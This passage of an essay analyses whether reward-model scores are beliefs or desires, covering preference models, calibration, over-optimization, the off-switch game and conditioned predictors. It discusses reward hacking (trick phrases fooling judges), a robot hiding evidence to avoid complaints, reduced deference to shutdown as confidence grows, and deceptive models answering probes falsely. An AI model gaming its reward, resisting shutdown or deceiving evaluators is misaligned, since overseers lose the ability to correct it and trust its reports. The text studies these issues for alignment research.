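This is the Bradley–Terry formula, where each answer's score is the log-odds that it is good. If two answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 of being good, their odds are 9 and 1.5, and people prefer the first 86 per cent of the time. Dividing both odds by 9 lowers the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.14 but leaves the preference rate at 86 per cent. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a set of answers is mostly good or mostly bad.

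The assumptions are strong. People in these studies often have to choose even when both answers are good or both are bad. If they toss a coin in those cases, the probability that they choose the first answer is

1/2 + (p₁ − p₂)/2

In the example, this is 65 per cent instead of 86. The preference now depends on the difference between the probabilities rather than the odds, so the Bradley–Terry formula no longer fits exactly. Suppose a third answer is good with probability 0.3. People choose the first over the second 65 per cent of the time, the second over the third 65 per cent, and the first over the third 80 per cent. Scores fitted to the first two comparisons would predict about 78 per cent for the third. Developers could let people declare a tie, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties. Discarding the ties would bring the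 data closer to what the derivation assumes.

Independence can also fail, as when the two answers to a question are "yes" and "no" and exactly one is correct. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of "yes" should prefer it 80 per cent of the time, but the formula for independent answers predicts 94 per cent. Here the difference between the answers' scores is half the difference between their log-odds of being correct.

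A preference rate of 70 per cent may also reflect differing tastes rather than uncertainty, with 70 per cent of people sure they prefer the first answer and the rest sure they prefer the second. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two studies in which the people comparing answers agreed with one another 68 and 72 per cent of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes how to train automatic judges to predict the share of people who prefer an answer. Such a prediction is a credence about a population's tastes, and it would be a credence about goodness only if goodness were defined by those tastes.

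Even a perfect fit would not show that the scores are credences, because the same formula can arise when the scores measure quality. Suppose every answer has a definite amount of quality, people perceive it with random error, and they choose whichever answer seems better. With a suitable distribution of errors, the probability of choosing the first answer is again σ(r₁ − r₂), where r is now the amount of quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of comparing two uncertain scores. For someone certain that a cure for malaria and a cup of tea are both good, only scores that measure quality, rather than confidence in goodness, could rank the cure higher.

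Wang and colleagues define a good answer as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference answer. The probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), and the unknown constant in the rewards cancels out. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set r_ref to an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the original model's answers. The result is a genuine probability, but of a comparative claim, so an answer that is preferred to a poor reference may still be poor.

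### How scores determine answers

The simplest way to use a score is *best-of-n* selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. As Park and colleagues observe, any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the selected answer unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the scores are probabilities, log-odds or arbitrary points.

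The actual probabilities do matter for deciding how many answers to generate. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the number needed to get at least one correct answer with probability C is

n = log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up

A 99 per cent chance of a correct answer takes 21 attempts if p is 0.2, but only 2 if p is 0.9. A system that used 0.9 for p when the true value was 0.2 would stop after 2 attempts, with only a 36 per cent chance of a correct answer.

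Developers can also use the scores for training. They adjust the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one they started with. If π is the trained model and π_ref the reference, they maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β·log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

over the answers that π gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

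π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula as r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z and substitute it into the quantity being maximized. The result is β·log Z minus β times the average of log(π/π*). That average measures how far π is from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They note that without the penalty, the best model would always give the highest-scoring answer, even if the score captured human preferences perfectly.

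If r/β = log P(G | x, y), then exp(r/β) = P(G | x, y), so the optimum is the distribution you get by conditioning on success. Wang and colleagues point this out, and the penalized scores in the cup example showed it.

However, scores fitted to comparisons are at best log-odds, not log-probabilities. When β is 1, training on log-odds multiplies each answer's original probability by its odds of being good. In the example of the robot and the cup, the odds of success were 0.25 for the rim, 1 for the body and 9 for the handle. Training on log-odds would give the handle a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.42 when conditioning on success.

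The difference is greatest for answers that are already good. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Training on the raw scores makes the second about ten times as probable relative to the first, although people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers. Conditioning on goodness makes it only 1.01 times as probable. They recommend replacing the raw score with log σ(r − r_ref), and found that models trained this way were more helpful, less harmful, and exploited flaws in the reward model less.

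Averaging log-odds can also favour answers that are less likely to be good. Suppose one style of answer is good 90 per cent of the time on every question, while another is good 99 per cent of the time on half the questions and 50 per cent on the rest. The average log-odds are 2.20 for the first style and 2.30 for the second, so a system that maximizes its average score prefers the second, even though it gives good answers only 74.5 per cent of the time overall. Each score correctly represents a credence about goodness, but the system does not value a style by how likely it is to give a good answer.

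Log-probabilities are also useful for combining several standards. Wang and colleagues compare two answers. The first has a 0.9 probability of being helpful and a 0.9 probability of being harmless, and the second has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their sums of log-odds are equal, because the second answer's very high probability of being harmless makes up for its low probability of being helpful. The sum of log-probabilities is higher for the first answer, which has a 0.81 probability of being both helpful and harmless, compared with about 0.45 for the second. These figures are correct if the two judgements are independent for a given answer.

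We can describe training on almost any score as conditioning on an event. If the scores have an upper limit r_max, we can invent an event G* that has probability exp((r − r_max)/β) for an answer with score r. The trained model's ideal behaviour is then the same as conditioning on G*. In the cup example with log-odds scores, G* has probability 1 for the handle and 0.11 for the body, though these grips succeed 90 and 50 per cent of the time. Like the wheel that can represent anyone's values, G* need not be anything that anyone would call good.

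The formula also describes an ideal that real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a result about where training would eventually converge only suggests what happens in practice. It cites evidence that, for the same departure from the reference model, training with an explicit penalty produces a higher score than stopping training early, but does not improve the quality the score is supposed to measure.

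### Accuracy and calibration

A reward model is *accurate* if it usually picks the answer that people prefer. It is *calibrated* if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it rates at 0.8 turn out to be good. A useful credence should be both. A model that gave every answer a score of 0.6 would be calibrated if 60 per cent of the answers were good, but its scores would not distinguish the good answers from the bad ones.

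*DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with people's choices on 891 pairs of answers, excluding ties. A proprietary model matched people's choices on 74 per cent of coding pairs and 88 per cent of mathematics pairs. A public model matched them on 57 and 71 per cent. Guessing would match 50 per cent. Some of the errors may reflect differences in taste, since no model can match everyone's choices when people disagree.

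Park and colleagues tested calibration by having language models complete each unfinished solution several times and counting how often they got the right answer. The reward model usually overestimated the success rate. On a standard set of mathematics problems, its predictions differed from the observed rates by an average of 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on which language model wrote the solutions. On harder competition problems, the average gap was 24 to 51 points.

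Part of the trouble is that the reward model's input includes the solution so far but not which language model will finish it. The same partial solution may have a 90 per cent chance of success with a strong model and 20 per cent with a weak one, so no single score can be right for both. After Park and colleagues retrained the reward model's final layer on the observed success rates for each language model, the average gap on the competition problems was at most 10 points.

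They also showed that miscalibration can lower accuracy when the reward model determines the number of attempts. The smallest language model answered 48 per cent of the standard problems correctly when the system chose the best of 64 attempts. With the original reward model determining the number, the system nearly always made only one attempt, and accuracy fell to 23 per cent. With the recalibrated reward model, it used about 64 per cent of the full number of attempts and reached 46 per cent accuracy.

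*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) converted the scores of many public reward models into probabilities that each of four answers was the best. The better-calibrated models were usually more accurate, but the correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. A small slip can ruin an answer to such a task, which may make confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

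Developers can recalibrate scores fitted to comparisons without retraining the network. *WildReward* (2026) describes fitting a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a probability that the higher-scoring answer is better, using half of the test data to fit the curve and half to check it. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the right conversion can differ between kinds of prompt. It can also go out of date during training, as the language model starts to give answers unlike those used to fit the curve.

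### High scores without good answers

A score can be almost perfectly calibrated and still be dangerous to maximize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of a model's answers get a score of 0.9, and nine in ten of these are good. Almost all the rest get 0.1, and one in ten of these is good. But one answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns it a score of 0.99, and all the answers with the trick are bad. The average calibration error is about 0.001, because the tricks are rare.

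Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers gives a good one 57 per cent of the time, and choosing from 16 raises that to 86 per cent. With 1,000 answers, the chance drops to 33 per cent, because the list will probably include a bad answer that the scorer mistakenly rates above the good ones.

Researchers call this *over-optimization*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in experiments where they moved a language model further from its starting point and measured the quality of its answers with a second, fixed reward model in place of people.

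Aouad and colleagues used a similar method to study how much more data helps. A scorer with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and they trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used these models to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The largest improvement before quality stopped rising grew very slowly, in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, doubling the improvement means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

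They also prove a result that helps distinguish credences from scores. If a reward model's score is the true expected quality of an answer given all the preference data, then the average score of the chosen answers equals their average true quality, however one uses the score to choose. An ideally rational scorer would already have allowed for the possibility that an impressive answer was a trick. So when scores rise while quality falls, the scores are no longer accurate expectations of quality for the answers the system now chooses.

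Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse language model. They trained judges to predict which of two stories a larger reference judge would prefer, then used these judges to train language models to write stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on human-written stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight comparisons, the language models trained with the other judges reached a higher peak, as measured by the reference judge. Even among judges that reasoned, an early version with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better language model than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

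In one case, the writer trained by a judge that reasoned reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. At that same point, a writer trained by a judge without special training was rated 542. Like chess ratings, these come from repeated pairwise contests. The results are consistent with the idea that training drives a writer towards its judge's mistakes, but Raychev and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause, and the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained.

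The reference judge is a learned model, trained on Reddit votes, and agrees with those votes 79 per cent of the time. A different judge preferred the stories from the verdict-only method in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm their advantage. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories that the verdict-only method produced at its peak opened with the same line. The reference judge still rated them highly, though few people would want to read many of them.

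A system that seeks what is good and a system that seeks a high score may behave alike until they get evidence that the score is wrong. Suppose each learns that a particular phrase always fools the judge. The first system stops treating the phrase as a sign of a good answer, so its P(G | x, y) falls for answers that rely on it. The second has found an easy way to raise its score. Training on a fixed reward model produces the second kind of behaviour if the language model happens to produce the phrase, because each use raises the score and makes the phrase more likely.

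### Agents that are unsure of their objective

A different approach makes an agent uncertain about what it should achieve. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both try to get what the person wants, but the machine has only credences about the person's preferences, which it revises as it learns. Its value for an action is the average of the possible utilities to the person, weighted by their probabilities given the action. This is Broome's desire as expectation, with degrees of goodness set by the person's preferences.

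Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to shred some papers. It is 70 per cent confident that the owner wants them gone, which would make shredding worth 10, and 30 per cent confident that the owner needs them, which would make it worth −20. Leaving them alone is worth 0. The expected value of shredding is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the robot should shred them.

The robot then notices a page headed "tax return", which is twice as likely to be in the pile if the owner needs the papers. Its credence that the owner needs them rises to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The value of shredding drops to 0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 20, or about −3.8, so the robot should not shred the papers.

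The robot reverses its choice only because its belief about the owner's preferences has changed. It still makes the same predictions about what the shredder would do to the paper. An anti-Humean can cite this as a case of a desire following a belief about what is good. A Humean can reply, as with the voter who changed their mind about whether philosophical ability mattered, that the robot's basic desire to serve the owner has stayed the same.

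*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why a machine might let people turn it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to turn it off. If the person knows what they want and chooses accordingly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. In the shredding example, the owner would let the robot shred the papers if they were unwanted and stop it if they were needed. Before the robot sees the tax return, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, compared with 1 for acting and 0 for switching off. After it sees the tax return, waiting is still worth about 5.4.

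But this incentive depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain that the papers are unwanted, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so acting is better if waiting has even a small drawback. People also make mistakes. Suppose the owner decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the papers are needed. Waiting is still much better when the robot is 70 per cent confident that the papers are unwanted, but acting is better once it is more than about 97.4 per cent confident. The robot is supposed to learn what the owner wants, and it has less reason to defer as it does.

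This can do harm when the robot is confident but wrong, which can happen if its list of possible preferences leaves out the true one. Suppose it considers only that the owner wants the papers gone or needs them for taxes. When it learns that the owner has paid the tax, it may become certain that the papers are unwanted, although the owner is keeping them because a late parent wrote notes in the margins. Designers could reserve some credence for preferences they have not thought of, but they would then have to decide how evidence should affect that credence. If ordinary evidence could reduce it to almost nothing, the robot would eventually stop deferring anyway.

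Later work relaxes other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot to have any beliefs and the human to make any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the human and the robot see different parts of the situation. Even a perfectly rational owner might stop the shredding because they do not know that the robot has already scanned every page. A robot that knows this and cannot tell the owner may have a good reason not to wait.

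In an assistance game, the robot also treats human feedback as evidence about what is good, not as the goal itself. If the owner complains about the shredding, the robot should become less confident that the owner wanted it. If engineers instead made avoiding complaints the goal, the robot could achieve it by hiding the empty folder. A robot that wanted to satisfy the owner's preferences would gain nothing by hiding the folder, because that would not bring the papers back.

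### When the theorems matter

A verifier's score is a credence in G conditional on the output y, so it has the consistent form V(A) = P(G | A). The assistance agent's expected values have the same form. Raw scores from pairwise comparisons are not credences until someone supplies a zero point, and without one it makes no sense to ask whether they satisfy the desire-as-belief equation.

For written answers, however, an obvious candidate for Å is the statement "this text is a correct answer to the question", which is true or false whether or not the language model ever produces the text. A verifier's rating of 0.8 could be either its credence in this statement or its credence that the output is good given that the text is the output. As shown earlier, requiring the credence in a fixed statement of this sort to always equal P(G | a) leads to a contradiction.

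In ordinary use, a verifier avoids the contradiction because it receives each text together with its result. If it learns that text y was the output and was correct, P(G | y) and its credence that y is correct both become 1. If it learns that some other text was the output, P(G | y) is undefined, so the credence that y is correct has nothing to match. The contradiction arises only if the system learns the result without learning which text produced it, for example if it is told only that the last answer passed. P(G | y) then becomes 1 for every text the model might have produced, but this information does not show that all of those texts are correct. A system that kept both credences would then have to let them differ.

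This problem does not arise for many reward models because their developers freeze them, so the same text gets the same score however many answers turn out to be good. But a frozen model's score can stop being a reasonable credence, as when the model still rates an answer at 0.99 after thousands of similar answers have turned out to be tricks.

As with the robot's frozen network, new evidence can still enter through the input, and the scores should be consistent with one another, as credences should be. Suppose a verifier rates a program at 0.6, but would rate it at 0.9 if it passed a set of tests and at 0.2 if it failed. The average of 0.9 and 0.2, weighted by the chances of passing and failing, must equal 0.6, so the chance of passing is 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If such programs actually pass 90 per cent of the time, at least one of the three scores is wrong.

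Developers can also change the reference answer. On Wang and colleagues' definition, this changes which answers count as good, much as retraining the robot changed which grips had a positive advantage. If developers replaced the reference with an answer that scored one point higher, another answer's probability of being good could fall from 0.8 to about 0.6, although neither that answer nor anyone's opinion of it had changed. The proofs hold Å fixed, so they do not apply across such a change.

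## Whether a conditioned predictor wants anything

Replacing a reward model's reference answer changes which answers count as good. With a goal-conditioned predictor, engineers can reverse the standard by changing one word. Suppose they enter "success" for one copy of the cup-lifting robot and "failure" for another. The first uses the handle 42 per cent of the time and succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts. The second uses the handle less than 4 per cent of the time and succeeds in 30 per cent. Both copies have the same weights, and their predictions imply the same success rate for every grip.

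This looks like the separation of belief from aim that Humeans describe. The voter who enjoys quarrels also shared the first voter's credences and wanted something different, but that voter is imaginary, whereas engineers can build the two robots. In 2023, *Conditioning Predictive Models* argued for a more general version of the point, that people can steer the same kind of predictor towards different targets.

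### Checking that the credences are the same

A language model predicts text partly from the label, so it may not give the same information under both labels even though its weights are identical. Luo and colleagues' model got only 17.1 per cent of its mathematics problems right when the critique described the answer as incoherent. The model may have used information about the right answers to avoid them, or it may have imitated someone who did not know them. Guessing at open-ended problems gives a score near zero, so a low score fits both explanations.

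Questions with two options would be more informative. Suppose a model picks either option equally often when the label is blank, and its predictions imply that one of them has a 0.9 probability of being correct. It will pick that option 90 per cent of the time under the label "correct" and 10 per cent under "incorrect". If its probabilities are well calibrated, it will be right 82 per cent of the time under the first label and 18 per cent under the second. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a score of 18 per cent is evidence that the model has kept its knowledge and is using it to pick wrong answers.

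Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a more general method. They infer a single degree of belief from a model's answers and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. If the same inferred degree of belief predicted a model's answers under opposite labels, that would be good evidence that only the aim had changed.

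Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or the board. A separate program could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Researchers could train a similar network on games labelled "win" or "lose". If the program found the same board state under both labels while the network chose different moves, the network's representation of the board would not depend on its aim.

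Some labels do affect what a model assumes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that if we learn someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that the treasure was already there yesterday. A model conditioned on the discovery will make the same inference. But wanting to find treasure is not evidence that there is any. The two copies in the test have the same credences before anyone enters a label. If a label changes their predictions about things they cannot control, it is working partly as an assumption, and a desire should not do that.

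### A label that nobody can change

An anti-Humean can object that the robot has no beliefs about goodness for its aims to follow. A better test would use a model whose label is fixed as "good" in training. Developers could make one by training a second model, which isn't given the label, to copy what the first does under the label "good". Suppose this second model votes on job candidates. If an argument convinces it that philosophical ability matters more than being easy to work with, it will start voting for Meane without being given a new aim. Two copies that agree about what is good will vote the same way.

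The Humean can reply that the developers could have copied the first model's behaviour under the label "bad" instead. The same argument would then make the model vote against Meane. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests a related experiment, in which developers exactly invert the reward for being helpful to learn whether agent-like behaviour comes from that particular reward or from reinforcement learning in general. If the inverted model could still tell which answers were helpful, the experiment would also show that a fixed aim can oppose a belief about what is good.

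The anti-Humean might call the inverted model irrational, but this requires a rule that the model breaks. Desire by necessity is a consistent candidate, but it does not follow from the axioms of probability. Alternatively, the anti-Humean might say that the inverted model knows only what people call good and does not itself believe that anything is good. That makes wanting something part of believing it good, and the Humean will say that this builds a desire into the definition of the belief. Fixing the label therefore removes the easy demonstration but does not settle the dispute.

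### The label, or the person who sets it

One possible answer is that the robot's desire is the label. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, defend a similar view of *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with written records of observations, beliefs, goals and plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents ran on a 2023 language model. One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That resident invited all the others, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

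Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory that begins "You desire that" and then states what it desires. They rely partly on the popular theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The sentence helps produce this disposition because the program uses the agent's goals to make plans and to select what the agent pays attention to.

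We would have evidence for this answer if changing only the label changed the system's aim, and if the system found new means when the old ones failed. If the venue closed, an agent that wanted a party would look for another venue, while an agent that treated the sentence only as a cue might keep sending people to the old address. The labels in Zhou and Levine's first experiments would fail an even easier test, since switching them had little effect on what the model did.

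Another answer is that the desire belongs to whoever sets the label. When someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, we can explain everything that happens by saying that the person wants to be warm. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes designs in which people type in an agent's goals and a language model interprets them, but it classes these goals as the agent's desires.

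This answer fits a system that accepts any label and does nothing to keep the one it has. It works less well when the label differs from what the user wants. Suppose an engineer enters "failure" by mistake and goes to lunch. The robot drops cups for an hour, although nobody wants it to. The engineer's desires explain why the robot has a label, but not why it chooses the rim.

### A disposition left by training

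The two copies of the robot also share a trained disposition to do what the label calls for. If this disposition is their desire, the label works more like a belief about what is required. An employee who only wants to follow instructions may support Meane on Monday and oppose him on Tuesday because the instructions have changed. On this reading, the two copies have the same desire but different beliefs, so the test no longer supports the Humean.

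The robot's behaviour with a blank label counts against this reading. An employee who wanted to follow instructions and had none would probably ask for some, whereas the robot goes back to using the handle 20 per cent of the time.

A trained disposition is a better candidate for a desire if it stays the same across many different prompts. Daily Nous (2025) quotes a report in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, says that Claude showed "consistent behavioral preferences". In several kinds of experiment, Claude tended to choose creative work, philosophical discussion and helping people, and to avoid tasks that might cause real-world harm. This is the company's own account, although outside philosophers carried out part of the evaluation.

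Some philosophers would accept this kind of evidence as enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. They stress that very simple creatures can meet this condition and that it does not require consciousness. An interpretationist could therefore say that one copy of the robot wants to succeed and the other wants to fail, without having to find the desire in the label or the weights.

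*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that language models give inconsistent answers to different users and prompts, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs or desires. It replies that if describing a system as an agent helps enough to explain what it does, that is at least good evidence that it is one. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. The strongest evidence would be an aim that stayed the same when labels, wording and users changed, and that predicted choices in unfamiliar situations.

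### Prediction without desire

The remaining answer is that the system predicts and wants nothing. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a well-aligned agent would not want to build a dangerous AI, whereas a predictor "doesn't care, it just outputs predictions". A model that continues an ambitious politician's speech need not be ambitious itself, though it may need to represent the politician's desires as facts about the politician.

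A pure predictor would also make each prediction as accurate as possible, without sacrificing accuracy now to make later predictions easier. One test in *Conditioning Predictive Models* checks for this trade-off. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then say they will ignore the answer and ask again. If the model names simpler experiments only when it can influence the choice, it may be trying to make its predictions come true.

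The result of training on human ratings is less clear. It could be a predictor conditioned on high ratings, or an agent that seeks them, perhaps while hiding some other aim. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the first possibility plausible but uncertain. Changing the label helps to distinguish the two, because a predictor should adopt whatever aim fits the new condition, whereas an agent might keep pursuing its own.

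Asking the model what it wants is less reliable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests asking questions such as whether it wants money and what it would do if people planned to shut it down or change its goal. A predictor imitating an ambitious person would also say that it wanted money, so the paper recommends comparing the answers with those of humans. Answers much more agent-like than a human's would be evidence that the model wasn't imitating a human, but a deceptive model could give any answers.

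Other reasons for denying that these systems have desires are more general. On the *hedonic theory*, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be true, so a system without feelings has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could be moved by duty without feeling any pleasure. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. But a system might lack those intentions and still have simpler desires.

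### Evidence from the brain

People's behaviour is also compatible with several of these answers, and the philosopher Timothy Schroeder has tried to narrow them down by tracing the causes of action in the brain. His chapter in *The Nature of Desire* (2017), edited by Federico Lauria and Julien Deonna, criticizes *cognitivism*, the view that all motivation comes from a single kind of state, such as a belief or a perception. His main target is T. M. Scanlon's version, which holds that judgements about reasons move people to act.

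Suppose you walk into your office and see a new book. Seeing it and thinking about it prepare several movements at once, such as reaching for the book or saying "book". A group of structures deep in the brain, the *basal ganglia*, suppresses all of these movements by default. Signals from perception and thought, together with the chemical dopamine from the brain's reward system, lead it to release one of them, and you pick up the book. Schroeder therefore argues that thought is only one of two factors in action.

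He considers how a cognitivist could reply that thought can cause action without the reward system. But if a movement breaks through the suppression, it resembles the involuntary tics of Tourette syndrome. Thoughts can also trigger actions through connections that past dopamine signals built, but these actions are habits, and most deliberate action is not habitual.

The cognitivist could instead identify the reward signal with a judgement about reasons. But Parkinson's disease kills the cells that send the signal to the basal ganglia, and patients who have trouble starting to move still say they have the same reasons to act as before. The signals also don't seem to reach the parts of the brain responsible for remembering judgements or being conscious of them.

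Finally, the reward signal might be only one component of a sincere judgement. Schroeder replies that a mere perception, such as the taste of a mango, can also activate the reward system and so lead to action. He tentatively concludes that a perception or thought is a desire if and only if it has the right connection to this system.

Gregory does not discuss this evidence in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, but his distinction between desire and motivation suggests a reply. A patient who believes there is good reason to stand up may want to stand up even though the desire has lost its power to move them. The mango is harder to explain. Gregory allows that drives, as opposed to desires, can move people and animals, but if many ordinary choices came from drives, his theory would explain much less of what people do.

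Schroeder's account also suggests a distinction between machines. A value network graded the training data for Amin and colleagues' robots but plays no part when the robots act on their own, so they are more like people acting from habit. A language model whose answers pass through a reward model has two factors when it chooses, since one network proposes several answers and the other determines which one the user sees.

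### A reward model that steers

A reward model's scores look like beliefs because developers train the model to match people's judgements, but they also look like desires because developers then use them to select or train behaviour. Each answer about the robot implies a different view of these scores.

| Where the desire is | What the scores are | Evidence in favour |
|---|---|---|
| In the label or setting, such as "keep the highest score" | Opinions about the answers | Switching to "keep the lowest score" reverses the choices and leaves the scores unchanged |
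| In the users or developers | Forecasts of their approval | The system adopts any new set of ratings, and nothing in it favours the old one |
| In the trained language model | Marks from a teacher | The same aims persist after developers remove the reward model, even under unfamiliar prompts |
| Nowhere | Evidence about which answers to predict | The right prompt makes the original language model behave like the trained one |

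The last experiment comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which asks whether a prompt can always reproduce what training on human ratings achieves. If it can, training need not have added a desire, though the prompt might have created one. The first experiment is easy to run on a system that chooses among finished answers, because a developer can make it keep the lowest-scoring answer without altering either network. A Humean can say that such a system's scores are beliefs and that its selection rule supplies the aim.

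Gregory's theory suggests that a single state could play both of the roles he attributes to desire. A reward model's score would do so if it responded to evidence about which answer there was most reason to give and could also determine the choice. If developers disconnected the reward model from the choice but kept computing its scores, those scores would no longer be desires on Schroeder's account, but on Gregory's they could still be desires that had lost their power to motivate.

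A reward model's scores can plausibly be called beliefs about what the language model should say only if they change in response to reasons. If the reward model is given evidence that a highly rated proof contains a false step, the proof's score should fall. If the reward model kept giving the proof 0.99, it would still steer the language model towards that proof, but there would be little reason to call the score a belief.
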